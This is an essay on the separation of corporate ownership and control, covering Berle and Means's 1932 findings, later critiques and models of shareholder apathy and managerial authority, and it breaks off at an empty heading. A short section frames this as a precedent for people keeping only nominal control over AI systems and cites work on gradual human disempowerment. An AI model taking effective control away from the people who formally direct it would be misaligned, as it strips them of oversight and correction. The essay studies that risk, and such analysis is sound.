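# Separation of ownership and control in corporations as a precedent for nominal human control of AI

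## What does it mean to own something without controlling it?

Ownership and control are separated in a large company when its shareholders have a claim on its profits but little or no direct say in how managers run it. Marks (1998) traces concern about this separation back at least to Adam Smith in the eighteenth century. The modern debate starts with *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (Berle and Means, 1932), which argued that the many shareholders of large American companies owned them while managers controlled them. The separation is now so ordinary that few people remark on it. Anyone who holds a few shares in a large company is commonly called a part-owner, though they will almost certainly never affect its decisions. This may also be a precedent for a future in which many people formally own or direct AI systems but do not decide what those systems do.

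### Shares, boards and managers

A corporation is an organisation that courts treat as a legal person, separate from the people who fund it or work in it. Wallace (2024) explains in *The Reality of Shareholder Ownership* that it can make contracts, hold property, be held liable for wrongs and sue over wrongs done to it. Universities, trade unions and local councils can all be corporations. The problem of ownership and control arises in business companies, and their legal personality is a large part of why control over them is worth having. In *Ownership and Organizational Form*, Hansmann (2006) gives the example of a worker in General Motors' Chevrolet division, whose employment contract is with General Motors, not with the division or a supervisor. Steel suppliers and car dealers also have their contracts with General Motors. Whoever can act in the company's name can therefore direct millions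 of relationships at once.

A share is a unit of investment in such a company. Its holder gets a portion of any profit the company pays out (the dividend) and usually a vote on who sits on the board. Adam Smith described two other features of shares in *On the Revenue of the Sovereign or Commonwealth*, the fifth book of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). A shareholder could sell to anyone but could never demand his money back from the company, whereas a member of an ordinary partnership could demand his money back but needed the other partners' consent to pass his place to a stranger. A shareholder could also lose only his stake, while a partner was liable for the firm's debts with his whole fortune. Smith thought this freedom from trouble and risk attracted many people who would never have ventured their fortunes in a partnership. It also means that a dissatisfied shareholder's easiest option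 is to sell, which leaves the company and its managers in place.

The board of directors is a small group legally in charge of the company's business. Shareholders elect the board, which appoints the senior executives and can dismiss them. Berle and Means counted both directors and senior officers as "management", because both have formally taken on the duty of running the business. Today, "managers" more often means only the executives, who do the job full time.

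Suppose a carmaker has to decide whether to close a factory. Shareholders vote on candidates for the board at the annual meeting, but the ballot doesn't mention the factory. As Marks points out, shareholders have no right to take part in day-to-day management, direct policy or set pay, although they do vote directly on a few rare matters such as mergers. The new directors later ask the chief executive for a plan to cut costs. The chief executive's staff compare several sites and propose closing this one, and the board approves the proposal after questioning it. Managers then choose the date, negotiate with the workforce and sell the machinery. A shareholder who objects can sell the shares or vote against the directors at the next meeting, but the factory may be gone by then.

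Every step in this chain is lawful, and each person in it holds authority that someone else granted, starting with the shareholders' vote. But the natural answer to who determined that this factory would close is the executives, who chose the options and figures, and then the directors, who could have refused.

### Income, formal authority and effective control

Someone who owns a bicycle has the use of it, has the recognised right to decide who rides it, and in practice does decide. These three things almost always go together, so nobody needs separate words for them. A farmer who works her own land likewise keeps the proceeds of the harvest, has the right to decide what to plant, and in practice decides what is planted.

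In a large company, the right to income, formal authority and effective control are split between different people. The right to income is the claim on what the business earns. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, or to appoint and dismiss those who decide. Effective control is the ability to determine what the company does in practice, whoever holds the formal right.

Berle and Means similarly distinguished having interests in an enterprise, having power over it, and acting with respect to it. Before the industrial revolution, the owner-worker did all three, as most farmers still did when Berle and Means were writing. During the nineteenth century, hired managers took over much of the acting, but the owner kept the interest and the power. In the corporate system, they argued, the owner lost the power too and kept only the interest.

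An owner does not lose control just by hiring someone. Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, noted that an owner who does nothing about her business is still its owner, and that one who hires a manager is exercising her power, not losing it. Similarly, a person who employs a driver still controls the car if the driver turns left when told to. An owner loses control when she would not get her way even if she tried. Means illustrated this with a child who inherits a business. The child owns it and has very important interests in it, but a guardian with hardly any stake of his own makes the decisions.

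The guardian has the legal right to decide, so in that example formal authority has moved along with effective control. Company shareholders are in an odder position because they keep their formal authority. A person with ten shares out of a billion has a little formal authority but no effective control. For this reason, Means defined control as the actual power to select the board, whether by holding the votes or by putting pressure on those who hold them, rather than as the legal right. He added that a bank can sometimes dictate policy to a company that owes it a lot of money, even if the bank chooses none of the directors. Such a bank has effective control over the company's affairs without any formal authority.

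The sociologist Max Weber made much the same distinction about power in general, separating the right to issue a command from the probability that people will obey it. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), a paper on who decides in organisations that use AI, draws on this point. Treating obedience as a probability makes effective control a matter of degree. Means also held that control has no sharp boundary, since everyone in a company from the president to the office boy has some control over some part of it. He thought the word was best kept for the major powers.

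*Diffuse nominal control* is formal authority shared by so many people that none of them, and often not even all of them together, determines what is done. The right is real even though the control is nominal. A million small shareholders who all voted the same way could replace a board tomorrow, but they might never do so, and the new board might not do what they wanted.

Most public corporations around the world have a controlling shareholder, according to the *Yale Law Journal* article *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, which gives Facebook and Google as American examples. A founder with a majority of the votes still has both formal authority and effective control. But Means observed that when one holder has a majority, ownership and control are almost completely separated for all the other shareholders. So whether a company's owners control it may depend on which owners are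 meant.

### Do shareholders own the company at all?

Lawyers and economists disagree about whether "owner" is the right word for a shareholder. They agree that shareholders do not own the corporation's assets. Means remarked that Henry Ford could point to the many factories he "owned". In law, the factories belonged to a corporation, and Ford and his family owned its shares. The dispute is about whether shareholders own the corporation itself or only the shares.

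Wallace reports a scholarly consensus that shareholders do not own the corporation, but he rejects it. *Who Actually Owns Corporations, Anyway?*, a Current Affairs magazine essay that follows the late legal scholar Lynn Stout, presents the majority view for a general audience. On this view, a shareholder is in roughly the same position as an employee or a lender, with only the rights that a contract spells out. These usually include a share of the profits, an invitation to an occasional meeting and a say in who manages the business. The essay also argues that if the corporation is a legal person, nobody can own it, just as nobody can own another human being.

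Langlois (2026) takes the other side in *The Corporation as an Evolved Organizational Design*. He argues that because no contract can foresee everything, somebody must hold the right to decide whatever the contracts leave open. The owner is the party who holds both that right and a claim on the income left over. In a business company, he says, that party is the shareholders as a group. Wallace also holds that shareholders own the corporation, but he accepts that it is a person, and infers that it is literally a slave and ought to be freed.

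English judges have given support to both sides of the question of whether shareholders own the company. In *Short v Treasury Commissioners*, a 1948 case about compensation for shares, the Court of Appeal said that shareholders are not part-owners of the company in the eyes of the law. When the House of Lords quoted that remark in 2003, Lord Millett immediately added that a company is both a legal person and a thing its shareholders own. Langlois, who recounts the two cases, thinks none of these statements was strictly necessary to the decisions, so they may not be binding.

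Who is right about ownership matters little to the question of control. Langlois treats ownership as a legal right and grants that managers have a great deal of control in fact. Following Hansmann's earlier work, he takes this as a reason to keep the legal right away from them, because managers who held both would be free to pursue their own aims. On Stout's view shareholders have less to lose, but they still elect the board, and Current Affairs concedes that they typically exercise the powers of ownership whatever the law calls them. Either way, many people hold votes that are supposed to govern the company, and whether those votes do govern it is still an open question. Saying that shareholders "own" a company need only mean that they hold its shares, with the votes and income that go with them.

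### Other people's money

Smith gave the classic reason to worry about such an arrangement. He wrote that the directors of a joint stock company (the forerunner of the modern corporation) were "the managers rather of other people's money than of their own", so they could not be expected to watch over it as closely as partners watch over theirs. He compared them to a rich man's stewards, who think small savings beneath their master's dignity and excuse themselves from making any. He did not expect the shareholders to make up for this lack of care, since most of them seldom claimed to understand the business and contentedly took whatever dividend the directors saw fit to pay.

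Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, read this as a worry about effort. A director who owns one per cent of the shares and works late to earn the company an extra £100 earns £1 for himself and £99 for others, so he may well go home. They contrast this with Berle and Means's chief worry, that those in control would enrich themselves. For example, a shareholder with 60 per cent of a company might make a million dollars by selling it property at an inflated price. This shareholder bears $600,000 of the company's loss but is still $400,000 better off, at the other shareholders' expense. A manager with a smaller holding bears less of the loss, and one who owns a fraction of one per cent gains almost the whole million.

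Smith concluded that negligence and waste must always prevail, more or less, in companies of this kind. He was too pessimistic about investors' prospects, since, as Ma and Shleifer point out, they have usually got their money back, often with a handsome return. But a good return is little evidence of control. A shareholder can do very well for forty years out of a company that has never done anything because she wanted it to. Whether people benefit from what is done is a separate question from whether they control it.

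### The comparison with AI

A similar gap could open between people and AI systems. Many people might own shares in companies where AI systems make the operating decisions, vote for the governments that regulate AI, or hold the user accounts from which AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) take instructions, while other people or the AI systems themselves determine what happens. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) distinguishes an agent's mandate, its authority to act for somebody, from the power to keep the agent running or shut it down, and notes that a customer can hold the mandate while a vendor operates the agent. *The Authority Resolution Framework* places the decisive power with whoever designs and configures an agent, since that person sets its objective and the actions it can take. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), a government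 can gain control at the people's expense, but several parties can also lose control at the same time.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase to mean a step-by-step loss of human influence over society, without any sudden takeover, as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. In their milder version, people may keep gaining from the capital they own while their part in economic decisions shrinks.

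## What did Berle and Means find in 1932, and were they right?

*The Modern Corporation and Private Property* rested on Gardiner Means's count of who controlled the 200 largest American railroads, public utilities and industrial companies at the end of 1929. Means published the count in his 1931 article, a year before the book. He estimated that the 200 companies held $81.2 billion in assets, about 47.7 per cent of the assets of all American corporations outside finance.

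Adolf Berle, a young New York lawyer, won a research grant in 1927 on condition that he study corporations with an economist, as Tsuk recounts in *From Pluralism to Individualism* (2005). He asked Means, a friend and graduate student, to join him. Berle later recalled that the book's first publisher, a legal press affiliated with the Corporation Trust Company, stopped publication after a few copies because it thought the book dangerous. Macmillan reissued it, and within a year it became a guide for many of the New Deal's economic programmes.

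### Five kinds of control

Means defined control as the actual power to choose the board, and he sorted companies by the source of that power. He called a company private if a compact group owned 80 per cent or more of its stock, as with the Ford Motor Company. A group with between 50 and 80 per cent had majority control and could elect the directors on its own. Control through a legal device meant that somebody commanded most of the votes without having put up most of the money. Means used this class only where the device separated ownership from control to a large degree.

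Minority control is less secure. A person or group owns less than half the stock, but enough to attract the votes of scattered shareholders, and no rival has a block that could do the same. Means set the minimum holding at roughly 20 per cent, with a few exceptions. Under management control, nobody has a block large enough to dominate, and the managers keep themselves in office. Means knew of no dominant holding above 5 per cent in any company he placed in this category. For holdings between 5 and 20 per cent, he usually recorded joint control by a minority and the management, and counted the company as half of each.

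Managers keep themselves in office through the proxy, an authorisation for someone else to cast a shareholder's vote. Before the annual meeting, the managers choose a proxy committee and invite each shareholder to sign a form transferring their vote to it. A small shareholder can sign, do nothing, or go to the meeting and cast a vote that will make no difference. The committee then elects the managers' candidates, and the next year management appoints another committee. The nearest parallel Means could find was the Catholic Church, where the Pope selects the cardinals and the cardinals select the next Pope.

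Means thought a 1929 fight over the Standard Oil Company of Indiana probably marked the line between minority and management control. John D. Rockefeller Jr., together with his family and charities, held 14.5 per cent of the votes and had been in substantial control for years. When he asked the chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign, Stewart refused and denied him the use of the company's proxy machinery, so Rockefeller had to write to the shareholders himself. Stewart had the whole board behind him and sought the support of the 16,000 employees who owned shares. During the contest, the company declared a 50 per cent stock dividend. Rockefeller won with 59 per cent of all votes outstanding. Means wondered whether a less rich and less prominent man could have kept control with the same stake.

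### How a small stake can control a large company

The most important legal device among the very large companies was the pyramid, a chain of companies in which each holds a majority of the next. Suppose an investor buys 51 per cent of company A. A owns 51 per cent of B, B owns 51 per cent of C, and C owns 51 per cent of D, which runs a railway. The investor's share of D's equity is

0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.51⁴ ≈ 0.068, or about 6.8 per cent.

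But 51 per cent is enough to choose a whole board. The investor chooses A's board, which casts A's votes to choose B's board, and so on down to D. If D's equity is worth $100 million, other people have supplied about $93 million of it and choose none of its directors.

Issuing bonds or non-voting stock makes the stake smaller still. If each of the four companies raises half its capital this way, 51 per cent of the voting stock represents 25.5 per cent of each company's capital. The investor's share of the capital at the bottom is then 0.255⁴, or about 0.4 per cent. Means calculated that two or three intermediate companies could reduce the stake needed for control to a fraction of one per cent.

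The Van Sweringen brothers controlled railroads through a pyramid of companies. Their money made up 51 per cent of the capital of the top company, 8 per cent of the next company's and 4 per cent of the one below that. It was less than 1 per cent of the capital of the Chesapeake and Ohio Railway, and 0.25 per cent of the capital of that railway's own subsidiary. With less than $20 million, they controlled eight major railroads with combined assets of over $2 billion. At some points in the chain they held a large minority stake instead of a majority, so their control depended partly on other shareholders staying passive.

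A pyramid also gives the person at the top a reason to move money up it. In *The Divergence of Interest Between Ownership and Control*, a chapter of the 1932 book, Berle and Means warned that controllers could shift profits from one company to another in which they owned a larger share. In the four-tier example, moving a dollar from D to A costs the investor about 7 cents as a part-owner of D and brings him 51 cents as a part-owner of A, a net gain of about 44 cents.

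Other devices separated votes from shares. When Dodge Brothers issued stock in 1925, four-fifths of the common shares and all the preferred shares carried no vote for directors. The investment firm Dillon Read could control the $130 million company with voting shares that represented less than $2.25 million. In a voting trust, shareholders give up their votes to trustees, who are often managers, and receive certificates that entitle them only to payments. The managers of the Pennsylvania Railroad used one to control the Pennroad Corporation, a new $90 million company. They offered the certificates to the railroad's shareholders, and those who bought them owned Pennroad but could not control it even if they all agreed.

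### The results

Means's figures for the 200 companies were as follows. "Wealth" means each group's share of the companies' combined assets.

| Who ultimately controlled the company | Share of companies | Share of wealth |
|---|---:|---:|
| Management | 44% | 58% |
| Holder of a legal device | 21% | 22% |
| Minority block | 23% | 14% |
| Majority owner | 5% | 2% |
| Near-complete (private) owner | 6% | 4% |
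| Receiver (in insolvency) | 1% | negligible |

People usually quote the figures for management control alone, which covered 44 per cent of the companies and 58 per cent of their wealth. Means put equal weight on the total for management control and legal devices, which was 65 per cent of the companies and 80 per cent of the wealth. Individuals who owned half the stock or more controlled only 11 per cent of the companies and 6 per cent of the wealth. The separation had gone furthest in the railroads, where managements or people using legal devices controlled 94 per cent of the assets, compared with 92 per cent in public utilities and 57 per cent in industrial companies.

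The 44 per cent figure measures ultimate control, so it includes some companies that had a large shareholder, where that shareholder was itself a company under management control. Suppose a railroad whose own shares are widely scattered buys a 30 per cent block in a second railroad. The second railroad has a dominant shareholder, so its immediate control is minority control. In such cases Means traced control back to the managers of the first railroad and counted both companies under management control. This is a reasonable way to find out whether human owners were in charge, but it gives a higher figure for management control than counting only companies without a large shareholder would.

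### American Telephone and Telegraph

AT&T was the largest public utility in the country and one of the clearest cases of dispersed ownership. No shareholder held as much as one per cent of the stock, and the 20 largest together held 4.6 per cent. One of those 20 was a director, who held 0.48 per cent. Means calculated that a hundred companies of AT&T's size would control all the wealth in the United States and employ the whole working population. They would also have enough shareholders to include every family in the country, if no family held shares in more than one of them.

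Time called the Bell telephone system, whose parent was AT&T, the largest nongovernmental organisation in the world, with assets of $4.23 billion. AT&T's president, Walter Gifford, appeared before a Senate committee that was considering a new federal commission for telephones and telegraphs. Time's *A.T. & T. v. U.S. Control* described him as bringing the power and prestige of 469,000 stockholders to bear against it. Gifford did not need any particular stockholder's agreement to do this. His influence came from the company's size, and no stockholder held enough shares to contradict him on the company's behalf.

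The company later advertised its scattered ownership as a virtue. Bell System's *1,600,000 Bell Telephone Share Owners* called the system an example of "American democracy in business". About half of the owners had fifteen shares or fewer, and no individual had as much as one-thirtieth of one per cent, so more than 1,500 of the largest individual holders would have had to vote together to make a majority. Means, by contrast, thought the shareholder in a management-controlled company usually acted as a rubber stamp, and in the occasional fight for power was like a populace supporting a palace revolution.

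Some of AT&T's largest recorded shareholders were brokers who held stock for many customers, so the records did not fully show who owned the company. A congressional committee had solved this problem for the Pennsylvania Railroad by tracing stock in brokers' names to its real owners. The largest owner was an employees' savings association with 0.34 per cent, and the top 20 together held 2.7 per cent. No director or officer held even a tenth of one per cent, so dispersed ownership was well established for that company, at least.

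### How much of the count was guesswork?

For most other companies Means had much less evidence. He had reasonably definite information for nearly two-thirds of the 200. For the rest he drew inferences from newspapers, lists of directors and sometimes what he called general "street knowledge". He warned that the classification involved a large measure of error and that many of the percentages were based only on careful guesses.

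Means's classification of the United States Rubber Company shows how he worked. Newspapers reported that the du Pont family had bought an important interest in the company, and later that the family was placing this interest in a new holding company. A du Pont director became the rubber company's president. One paper put the family's stake at 14 per cent, and the company had some 26,000 other shareholders. Means concluded that the family had minority control. Each step is sensible, but 14 per cent is below his usual threshold of 20 per cent, so a different researcher with the same clippings might have recorded joint control.

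The errors were probably more common among industrial companies, which Means said were the least accurately classified. When he compared his earlier classification for 1927 with the congressional data on railroads, he found almost no mistakes. But regulators had forced railroads and utilities to publish far more than manufacturers did.

The sociologist Maurice Zeitlin later made this the centre of his attack on the thesis. In *Corporate Ownership and Control* (1974), he separated the companies in the 1932 tables that Berle and Means had placed firmly under management control from those they had placed there only presumptively. The firm cases made up 22 per cent of the 200 companies, half the usual figure, and only four of the 106 industrial companies (3.8 per cent). About half of the best-known figure in the debate therefore rests on presumption, and the presumption was greatest in manufacturing,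 though this does not show that owners controlled the doubtful companies.

### Whom should the company serve?

Berle and Means argued that, if they were right about the facts, the traditional case for letting owners keep all the profit no longer fit either shareholders or managers very well. That case was that owners would use their property more efficiently in order to earn more. But shareholders who have handed the use of their property to others cannot respond to higher profits by using it better. Managers can, but under the traditional rule they get none of the extra profit.

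Berle and Means considered three answers to the question of whom a company should serve. The first was that the law could treat managers as trustees who must run the company solely for the benefit of its security holders. They objected that most of American industry would then be operated for inactive people who took no responsibility for it. The second was that the law could hold that investors had agreed in advance to whatever the managers chose to do. They feared this would create an oligarchy and probably an era of plunder. They preferred the third answer, that the company should serve society as a whole. They argued that shareholders had given up the right to have the company run only for them when they gave up control and responsibility. If company leaders put forward a programme of fair wages, job security, reasonable service and stable business, and the community accepted it, the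 shareholders' interests would have to give way.

Giving up control may weaken the shareholders' claim, but that doesn't settle who should have what they lose. Berle and Means argued that it should go to the community rather than the managers because large corporations had so much power. Tsuk argues that readers in 1932 took this concern about corporate power to be the book's main message. On her account, Berle and Means saw large companies as centres of coercive power comparable to states, and thought companies had to use that power for the public. Lawyers in the 1980s, who were more interested in investors' returns, reinterpreted the book as being about the risks to shareholders. Mizruchi (2004), in *Berle and Means revisited*, also reads it as a warning about democracy, because the new managers had escaped pressure from the wider public as well as from stockholders.

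Berle and Means's argument that shareholders weakened their claim to the profits by giving up control is open to doubt. Nobody thinks that the child in Means's example has a weaker claim to the profits of her business because a guardian runs it. If anything, her inability to protect herself is a reason to hold the guardian to a stricter duty. Berle and Means could reply that the shareholder chose to be passive and the child did not. But a person who buys ten shares of AT&T never had any control to give up, and she bought them expecting a return. She has also put her money at risk, and people may be unwilling to supply capital if they think others will decide how much of the profit they deserve. Shareholders' lack of control is a better reason to deny that they have the only claim to the profits than to deny that they have a strong one. Berle and Dodd had the same disagreement in their debate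 about managers' duties, and the securities laws that followed also dealt with it.

### Was ownership really dispersed?

People who judge whether Berle and Means were right often conflate three claims: that ownership was dispersed, that managers therefore controlled the companies, and that the owners were therefore worse off. The evidence for each claim is different, and it is strongest for dispersed ownership.

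The federal government made the first big check of Berle and Means's findings. In *The Distribution of Ownership in the 200 Largest Nonfinancial Corporations* (1940), staff working for the Temporary National Economic Committee, a joint inquiry by Congress and federal agencies, examined the largest recorded shareholdings in each company. In about 140 of the 200, they found one interest group with a block of shares large enough, taken together with other signs such as seats in management, to put the company more or less definitely under the control of owners. The other 60 or so (30 per cent) had no such group.

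The committee's study is often cited as a refutation of Berle and Means, and it did show that owners were more visible than readers of the book might have thought. But Means himself had classed only 44 per cent of companies as management-controlled, and that figure included companies whose dominant shareholder was another management-controlled company. The committee's staff also counted smaller blocks of shares as enough for control. The two studies differ more over how large a holding gives its owner control than over who held the shares.

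Widely held companies are generally much less common outside the United States. In *Corporate Ownership Around the World*, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1999) took the 20 largest listed companies in each of 27 wealthy economies and traced each one's chain of ownership to the person or body at the top. They called a company widely held if nobody at the end of the chain had 20 per cent of the votes. About 36 per cent of the companies were widely held, while families controlled 30 per cent and states 18 per cent. All 20 companies were widely held in Britain, 16 of the 20 in the United States, and none in Mexico. With a 10 per cent threshold, the overall widely held share fell to 24 per cent.

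So the company that Berle and Means described is common among the largest firms in a few countries and unusual elsewhere. Becht and DeLong (2005), in *Why Has There Been So Little Block Holding in America?*, treat the American pattern as what needs explaining. They write that most other countries have powerful families that control many companies through large blocks of shares, sometimes using pyramids and shares with extra votes. This matters for using the corporation as a precedent because large organisations can evidently grow and raise capital without their main owners giving up control, although the smaller shareholders in a family-controlled company may have no more say than those of AT&T.

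Holderness (2009) concluded that ownership of American companies was about as concentrated as ownership elsewhere. In *The Myth of Diffuse Ownership in the United States*, he studied a representative sample of 375 American public companies and found that 96 per cent had a shareholder with at least 5 per cent of the stock. Together, these large shareholders owned 39 per cent of the average company's stock.

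Holderness's result and the others can all be correct. A representative sample of public companies consists mostly of firms much smaller than AT&T, while Berle and Means wrote about the very largest. The results also depend on the threshold used. If five unrelated investors each hold 8 per cent of a company, 40 per cent of its stock is in large blocks, slightly above Holderness's average. By Means's usual rule, none of the five would have minority control, and each would need the others' support to replace the board.

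Cheffins and Bank surveyed the historical studies in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* and defended the 1932 account. They accepted that American public companies have never all followed one pattern, but concluded that the separation of ownership and control is still the right reference point for analysing how these companies are governed. This seems fair for the largest companies, but dispersed ownership was an overstatement as a description of American business in general, let alone business worldwide.

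### Did managers therefore control the companies?

Means classified companies as management-controlled largely by elimination. He looked for an owner with enough stock to dominate and, if he found none, inferred that the managers were choosing their own successors. The proxy system makes this a good default assumption, since somebody has to nominate the directors and the managers are already in place. But he did not observe managers in each company overruling their shareholders.

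Zeitlin thought the inference was unsafe, and suggested that the separation of ownership and control might be a "pseudofact" that social scientists had accepted too readily. A family can spread its holdings among relatives, trusts and other companies so that no single entry in the share register looks large. Banks may have influence through loans and board seats. Zeitlin thought researchers had to study these connections in each company to decide who controlled it, rather than rely on a fixed percentage. Means would have agreed with some of this, since he recognised the power of lenders and thought joint control was probably more common than his table showed.

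Challenges to managers provide some direct evidence of how secure their control was. Shareholders of the Childs restaurant chain removed a management that critics accused of trying to make customers vegetarian. In 1929, Youngstown Sheet and Tube's managers faced a new minority group led by the financier Cyrus Eaton, and apparently preferred to give up the company's independence in a merger with Bethlehem Steel. Means called management control comparatively secure where stock was widely scattered, but he never thought it absolute.

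Managers in such companies usually made the decisions, though shareholders could remove them and seldom did. How much control shareholders kept depends on how far managers changed their behaviour to avoid provoking them. Means's percentages don't measure this, because a manager who always anticipates what shareholders want would appear in the same row of his table as one who ignores them.

### Were the owners worse off?

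Berle and Means expected harm because the people who control a corporation can have different incentives from its shareholders. Shareholders want the company to earn as much as it can at reasonable risk, pay out a fair share of the profits, and keep the stock easy to sell at a fair price. If those in control mainly want money for themselves, they can do better by diverting profitable business to a firm of their own, or by trading on what they know before shareholders do. Berle and Means pointed to several railroads that had gone into receivership or financial difficulty between 1900 and 1915 after mismanagement that apparently enriched the people in control. One of them also knew a company president who was planning to redeem preferred stock at $110 while it was selling at about $60. The president delayed telling his own board for fear that some directors would rush to buy the stock.

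But this conclusion depended on the controllers' motives. If they cared more about prestige, and people judged a manager's success by profits, their interests might align with the shareholders'. Managers could also depart from the shareholders' interests without taking anything for themselves, for example if professional pride led them to pay higher wages or make better products than competition required. Berle and Means did not measure which of these motives was most common.

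In *The Literature of Economics*, Stigler and Friedland (1983) compared management-controlled companies with others, using data from around the time of Berle and Means's book. If managers were free to serve their own interests, management-controlled companies should have paid their managers more and earned lower profits. Stigler and Friedland found no significant difference in either, and remarked on how long economists had accepted the thesis without running such a simple test.

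Demsetz and Lehn (1985) ran a larger test on more recent data in *The Structure of Corporate Ownership*. Among 511 large American companies, the five biggest shareholders held about a quarter of the stock on average, but their share ranged from almost none to almost all of it. Demsetz and Lehn found no relation between concentrated ownership and higher accounting profits. They argued that owners choose how concentrated to be. A very large company needs more capital than a few people will want to risk in one place, so its owners accept weaker supervision in return for size and diversification. Owners hold larger blocks where close supervision is worth more, for instance because the firm's fortunes are unstable. If each company has roughly the ownership that suits it, comparing companies will show no relation between concentration and profit, even though dispersing a particular company's ownership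 might still harm it.

These results count against the strong view that dispersed ownership regularly ruined investors. They are weaker evidence that owners without control were safe. The usual test compares companies run by managers with companies run by large shareholders, but Berle and Means thought a large shareholder could plunder a company too, for instance by selling it property at an inflated price. If small shareholders lose about as much to managers in one company as they do to a dominant family in another, the two companies will show similar profits, and comparing them will not reveal the harm.

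## Why do many owners together fail to control a company?

In a company with no large shareholder, small shareholders hold nearly all the votes and could together replace the whole board at the next meeting. They seldom try, and those who do face managers who are better organised and know more about the business.

### Apathy and free riding

Suppose a woman holds $10,000 of shares in a company worth $10 billion. If better directors would raise the company's value by 1 per cent, she would gain $100. To vote well, she would have to read the accounts, look into the candidates and judge whether the board's critics are right, which might take a weekend. That work earns her the $100 only if her vote changes the result. If the chance of that is one in a thousand, the work is worth ten cents to her. Her sensible choice, known as rational apathy, is to sign the proxy form unread or throw it away.

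Free riding is a problem even when somebody knows exactly what to do. Suppose a new board would certainly add $100 million to the value of a $10 billion company, and a campaign to elect it would cost $1 million. Together, the shareholders would gain a hundred times what the campaign cost. But a shareholder who pays for the campaign gets only her own share of the gain, so it is worth paying only if she owns more than 1 per cent of the company, or over $100 million of shares. Everyone else does better by waiting for another shareholder to pay.

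The economist Mancur Olson gave the general form of this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People with a common interest often fail to act on it, because each gets the benefit whether or not they contribute. Olson expected small groups to do better than large ones, and thought a group had the best chance when one member stood to gain enough to justify undertaking the whole effort alone. In a company, that member would be a large shareholder.

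Whether shareholders have reason to monitor a company depends on the money they have at stake as well as the percentage they own. Leech (2002), in *Shareholder Voting Power and Ownership Control of Companies*, notes that 1 per cent of the hundredth largest British company was worth about £29 million, which is a good reason to read the accounts. So apathy explains the behaviour of people with small savings much better than that of pension funds or rich families. Apathy fitted the companies Berle and Means wrote about fairly well. According to Cheffins, in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle–Means Corporation*, most of their shareholders, apart from those with enough votes to count on winning, were individuals with tiny stakes who had neither the aptitude nor the inclination to intervene.

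### Who writes the ballot?

Even shareholders who vote can choose only among the options on the ballot. Leech describes shareholder voting as a choice between management's recommendations and any counter-proposals from other owners. The managers' candidates for director are usually the only ones, and where the candidate with the most votes wins, an unopposed candidate needs just one vote. If 60 per cent of shareholders want a different strategy, but nobody has nominated directors who would pursue it, they have no way to vote for it.

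Making a counter-proposal is expensive, and a challenger bears far more of the cost than the managers do. Suppose each side in a contested election spends $5 million on letters, advisers and phone calls. The managers spend the company's money, so if they own 0.1 per cent of the shares, their campaign costs them $5,000. A challenger who owns 2 per cent pays the full $5 million herself. If her victory adds 1 per cent to the value of a $10 billion company, her shares gain $2 million, so she is $3 million worse off unless the company repays her.

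The proxy system mostly helped whoever collected the forms, although it could have made shareholders stronger by letting them vote without travelling to a meeting. *Voting Rights in Corporate Governance* (2024), a law review article, argues that the rules on delegating votes, along with others such as those on how many votes each share carries, shaped control of companies in the twentieth century. Later legal changes made it easier for challengers to use the proxy system.

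### Selling instead of voting

A shareholder with $10,000 of shares who thinks a new plan will cost the company 5 per cent of its value has $500 at stake. Voting against the plan saves her the $500 only if her vote changes the result, while selling before the price falls saves it for certain. Selling takes a few minutes, and even if the price has already fallen, it protects her from the managers' next mistake.

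These sales also change who votes. Suppose 1,000 people own one share each, and 550 of them oppose the plan. If 150 of the opponents sell to people who like it, the plan passes by 600 votes to 400, although nobody has changed their mind. *The Voting Premium* (Levit, 2026) models company votes in which shareholders trade first, and whoever owns the shares afterwards votes. The vote then reflects the views of the current owners, but the people with the strongest objections may have already sold their shares.

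Selling can still put some pressure on managers, because a low share price may attract a takeover. Selling is also harder for large shareholders, who may push the price down when they sell. Leech gives this as one reason some American pension funds began to use their votes. But a small shareholder nearly always finds it easier to sell her shares than to change anything by keeping them.

### Who knows enough to decide?

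Managers can often get their way even when a single owner has every right to overrule them, because they know more than she does. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents a simple model of this, using "real authority" to mean effective control.

In the model, an owner and a manager can carry out one of several projects, or none. At first all the projects look alike to both of them, and at least one is bad enough that neither would pick at random. Each then investigates. The owner learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the manager does so with probability e. If the owner is informed, she picks her own favourite, whatever the manager recommends. If only the manager is informed, he recommends his favourite. She accepts it, because she expects to gain something from it and can't identify anything better. If neither is informed, they do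 nothing. The manager's choice therefore prevails with probability

(1 − E)e.

If the owner is informed one time in ten and the manager nine times in ten, the owner makes her own choice in 10 per cent of cases. In 81 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.9), only the manager is informed, so he has effective control even though the owner keeps all the formal authority. In the remaining 9 per cent, neither is informed and nothing happens.

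Anything that makes it harder for the owner to investigate gives the manager more control. One such obstacle is having too much to supervise, as when an investor who owns shares in 500 companies spends ten hours a year on them and so has 72 seconds for each. Another is urgency. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it. They see the same pattern at several levels of a company. Shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions propose.

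The owner in the model has more power than a real small shareholder, because she can overrule the manager once she is informed. A shareholder with a millionth of the votes who discovers that a merger is a mistake still has to persuade about half a million other people. But the owner in the model accepts the manager's proposals only because she expects to gain from them on average. If she expected to lose, she could refuse them all without investigating any. Shareholders have a similar power over the few matters, such as mergers, that need their approval.

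Aghion and Tirole also consider several owners who share the profit equally. Each investigates separately, and the group is informed if any one of them is. If the cost of investigating rises with the square of the effort, free riding makes the group less likely to be informed than a sole owner. Suppose a sole owner would choose to be informed half the time. If the manager's effort stays the same, two owners would be informed 36 per cent of the time, and ten owners 31 per cent. With more owners, the figure levels off at about 30 per cent.

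This loss is surprisingly small, but only if the first few minutes of checking take almost no effort, so that huge numbers of people each glance at the accounts. If each owner had to spend an hour before learning anything, and a millionth of the gain was worth less than an hour of their time, nobody would look at all. Adding owners can even improve supervision if each can learn a little with little effort but none can learn much. The number of owners matters less than whether any of them has enough at stake to start looking.

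### How can 1 per cent of the votes beat 99 per cent?

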